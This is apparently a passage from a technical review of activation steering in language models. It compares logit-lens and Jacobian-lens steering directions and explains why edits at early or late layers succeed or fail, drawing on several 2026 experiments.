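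In another comparison, editing every layer helped two models and harmed a third. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language, then derived steering vectors from how the hidden states began to shift as they phased in the weight changes. Editing all layers instead of one raised the average rate of the desired styles from 64.7% to 81.2% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 32.0% to 34.3% in Gemma-4-E2B. In Mistral-7B it lowered the average rate from 42.5% to 35.4%, and the rate for analogies fell from 16.6% to 0.3%.

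Besides editing a different number of layers in the two setups, Kunda and colleagues used different weight changes and didn't match the total length of the edits.

Vectors from successive layers can also overlap. If an edit at layer 10 shifts the stream by 1 and the shift persists, a vector measured at layer 11 already includes it, so adding both shifts the stream by 2. This might explain some of the harm from editing every layer. One way to avoid the overlap is to recalculate the probe edit at each layer from the probe's current reading, so that it adds only what is missing. This is almost nothing if the previous edit is intact, but enough to replace the old value again if later layers have restored it.

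### Separable but not steerable

An early edit can fail without fading if the model can't yet use its direction. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested a way to identify such layers before steering. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalizer and output matrix $W_U$ to an earlier hidden state, as if the model had stopped there. Accessibility is the fraction of prompts for which this gives the right next token:

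$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_v\left(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\right)_v = t_i\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is the correct token for prompt $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the top prediction matches it and 0 otherwise. This measure needs no training, unlike a probe.

The main experiments used the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and five kinds of question, such as sums, days of the week and opposites. For each kind, Billa chose one answer and computed a steering vector at every layer by taking the average hidden state for prompts with that answer and subtracting the average for the others. Billa then measured how much the vector raised the answer's probability on the other prompts.

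A trained linear probe separated the two groups with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including the first, but steering at early layers had no effect. For sequences such as days of the week, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the answer's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a probe can separate almost any two groups, whether or not the model uses the distinction the probe finds.

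Accessibility was zero in layers 0 to 15 and rose sharply near the end of the network. For four of the five kinds of question, steering at the layer where accessibility peaked worked as well as steering at the best layer, or almost as well. The paper's tables are inconsistent about the fifth, geography. In a separate demonstration, a vector from London towards Paris changed Gemma's completions when applied at layer 22 but had no effect at layer 13.

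Accessibility and the effect of steering both tend to increase with depth, so they would be correlated even if neither influenced the other. After adjusting for depth, the correlation across layers was 0.51, still well above zero.

Billa also compared 24 pairs of opposing concepts, such as Europe and Asia or loud and quiet, in five models from the Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Concepts with higher peak accessibility were easier to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with almost no accessibility, which could hardly be steered. Among concepts with a peak above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the two Qwen models and Llama.

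These results fit the view that a steering vector works mainly by passing directly to the output, where the final layer maps it to a particular word. If the vector doesn't point towards that word, adding it won't directly raise the word's probability. In Gemma, for example, the vector for odd and even numbers ranked the target word below more than 13,000 others, and it barely changed the answer despite moderate accessibility.

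Changes at early layers can still affect the output, even though the early edits failed. On the arithmetic prompts, random noise at layer 18 changed Gemma's output scores 2.5 times as much per unit of length as noise at layer 24. Norm growth may explain much of that difference.

However, the steering vectors differed in length as well as direction. The one for Europe and Asia had a norm of 112.5, compared with 13.9 for odd and even numbers. Early vectors may also have been shorter because the stream itself was shorter. Some of the apparent effect of accessibility could therefore come from length, and the fixed-fraction test would help to separate the two. The experiments also cover only single-token answers, so they may not apply to edits that work by changing an intermediate step.

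### Directions for later computation

An edit to an intermediate step needs a direction that later layers treat as an input. This can be very different from the direction that makes the final layer produce a word. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared the two in Gemma-3-4B-it, a chat model with 34 layers. For a word $w$, the logit lens uses its row $u_w$ of the output matrix. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses

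$$d_{w,\ell} = J_\ell^\top u_w$$

where $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the final hidden state, averaged over many texts. The result is the direction at layer $\ell$ that, on average, most increases the word's score after passing through the remaining layers. At layer 8, the two directions for a word had an average cosine of only 0.06. By layer 33, it was 0.79.

The researchers used prompts such as "Q: France / A:", preceded by examples showing that the task was to name the capital. One edit pushed the stream at the last token towards another answer, such as "Tokyo", by adding a vector with the same norm as the stream. The other edit changed "France" to "Japan" in the stream at the country token and left the model to compute the capital. For this edit, they removed the stream's component along the "France" direction and added one twice as long along the "Japan"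 direction. As a benchmark, they copied in the whole stream at the country token from a prompt that contained "Japan".

| Task | Logit-lens push works from | J-lens push works from | J-lens swap, best layer | Copying the whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Layer 7 | Layer 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | Layer 6 | Layer 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Word to its opposite | Layer 7 | Layer 22 | 0% | 80% |
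| English to French | Layer 8 | Layer 27 | 1% | 88% |

A push counts as working once it makes the new word the top prediction in at least 90% of cases. Random pushes of the same length did so in at most 4% of cases.

The logit-lens push worked at about a fifth of the model's depth, while in Billa's transformers answers became accessible only in about the last quarter. The models and tasks differ, but an early edit can clearly reach the output if its vector points towards the right word and is long enough. Billa's failures therefore don't show that low accessibility rules out all early steering. Low accessibility mainly predicts that a difference-of-means vector will fail at its usual length.

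Swaps using the J-lens direction succeeded much more often than swaps using the logit-lens direction. On the two factual tasks, J-lens swaps succeeded in 73% and 45% of cases, while logit-lens swaps at the same layers succeeded in 2% and 16%. The J-lens edits moved the stream by only 1–5% of its length, so a small edit can have a large effect if later layers use its direction.

Comparing a swap with a copy of the whole stream can also reveal a bad direction. Copying the stream changed the answer in 80% of the opposites, while the J-lens swap almost never did. The model could clearly use the information at that token, so the swap must have changed the wrong part of it. Zahedi and colleagues found that the J-lens couldn't read most of these words at their own tokens in early layers. They suggest the lens averages over too many uses of words with several meanings, and recommend checking that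 it can read a word before using that word's direction for a swap.

Directions derived from later computation also mattered in a much larger model. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), Lee, O'Neill and colleagues connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters. They then edited the stream at the image tokens that showed a dog, using a J-lens direction for "cat" scaled to 20% of the average norm there. "Cat" overtook "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 tests. At the same length, a random direction, the row for "cat" in the output matrix, and the difference between average cat and dog images each succeeded at most once.

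The model still named the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 tests, so the edit hadn't simply wiped out the image. But the same method changed at most one of 12 answers in three smaller Qwen3 models, whatever the length of the edit. Lee and colleagues note that these models also differ from GLM-5.2 in training, so size may not be the reason.

This experiment and Billa's both show that a difference of means measured at the edited layer isn't always a usable direction, but it can still be a good starting point. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, uses such differences for edits in deep layers because the hidden states there don't use the same directions as the output words. If such an edit fails, it is worth trying a J-lens direction of the same length before concluding that later layers undid it.

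### Why moving the edit later has a limit

The simplest remedy for an early edit that fades is to make it at a later layer, where there is less dilution and fewer layers can undo it. But an edit to an intermediate concept has to come before the layers where the model uses that concept.

Zahedi and colleagues found the layer at which editing the original token becomes too late in their question-and-answer prompts. They replaced the residual stream at "Russia" with the stream from a prompt about Japan. The model answered "Tokyo" when they did this at any layer up to 21, but "Moscow" from layer 22 onwards. By then, attention had already carried the information about Russia to later tokens, so changing it at its original position didn't affect the answer.

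The same thing can happen in two-step questions. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model first has to identify Texas. At layer 21, the researchers swapped "Texas" for "California" at the token "Dallas". The most likely answer changed from Austin (92% probability) to Sacramento (89%). Across their two-step questions, swapping the state or country at the city token could redirect 92–98% of answers.

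The lens also decoded "Texas" at the last token, around layer 25, but the model didn't use the state's name there. So moving the edit to a later position where the concept is still readable may not help.

Some edits work only in a very narrow range of layers. Swapping "undue" for "rural" in a prompt that asked for opposites produced "urban" only at layers 18 to 20. Before layer 18, the J-lens couldn't read the words properly, and after layer 20, later tokens had already attended to the original word. Swapping "comfortable" for "unfold" never worked, because the lens couldn't read "comfortable" until later tokens had already attended to it.

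A researcher can find the upper limit for the edit layer by copying the whole stream from a matching prompt at one layer after another and noting where the copy no longer changes the answer. The lower limit is the layer at which the chosen direction starts to work. If there are no layers between these limits, the researcher can find a better direction, copy the whole stream, or edit the answer directly at the last token.

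Even at the last token, an edit can come at too late a layer if the model still has to compute something from it. This happened in Othello-GPT, where edits that started too late left too few layers to work out new legal moves, and probably also in one pair of games in *MetaOthello*. An edit that directly raises an output word's score doesn't have this problem, since it only has to pass through the final normalizer and the output matrix.
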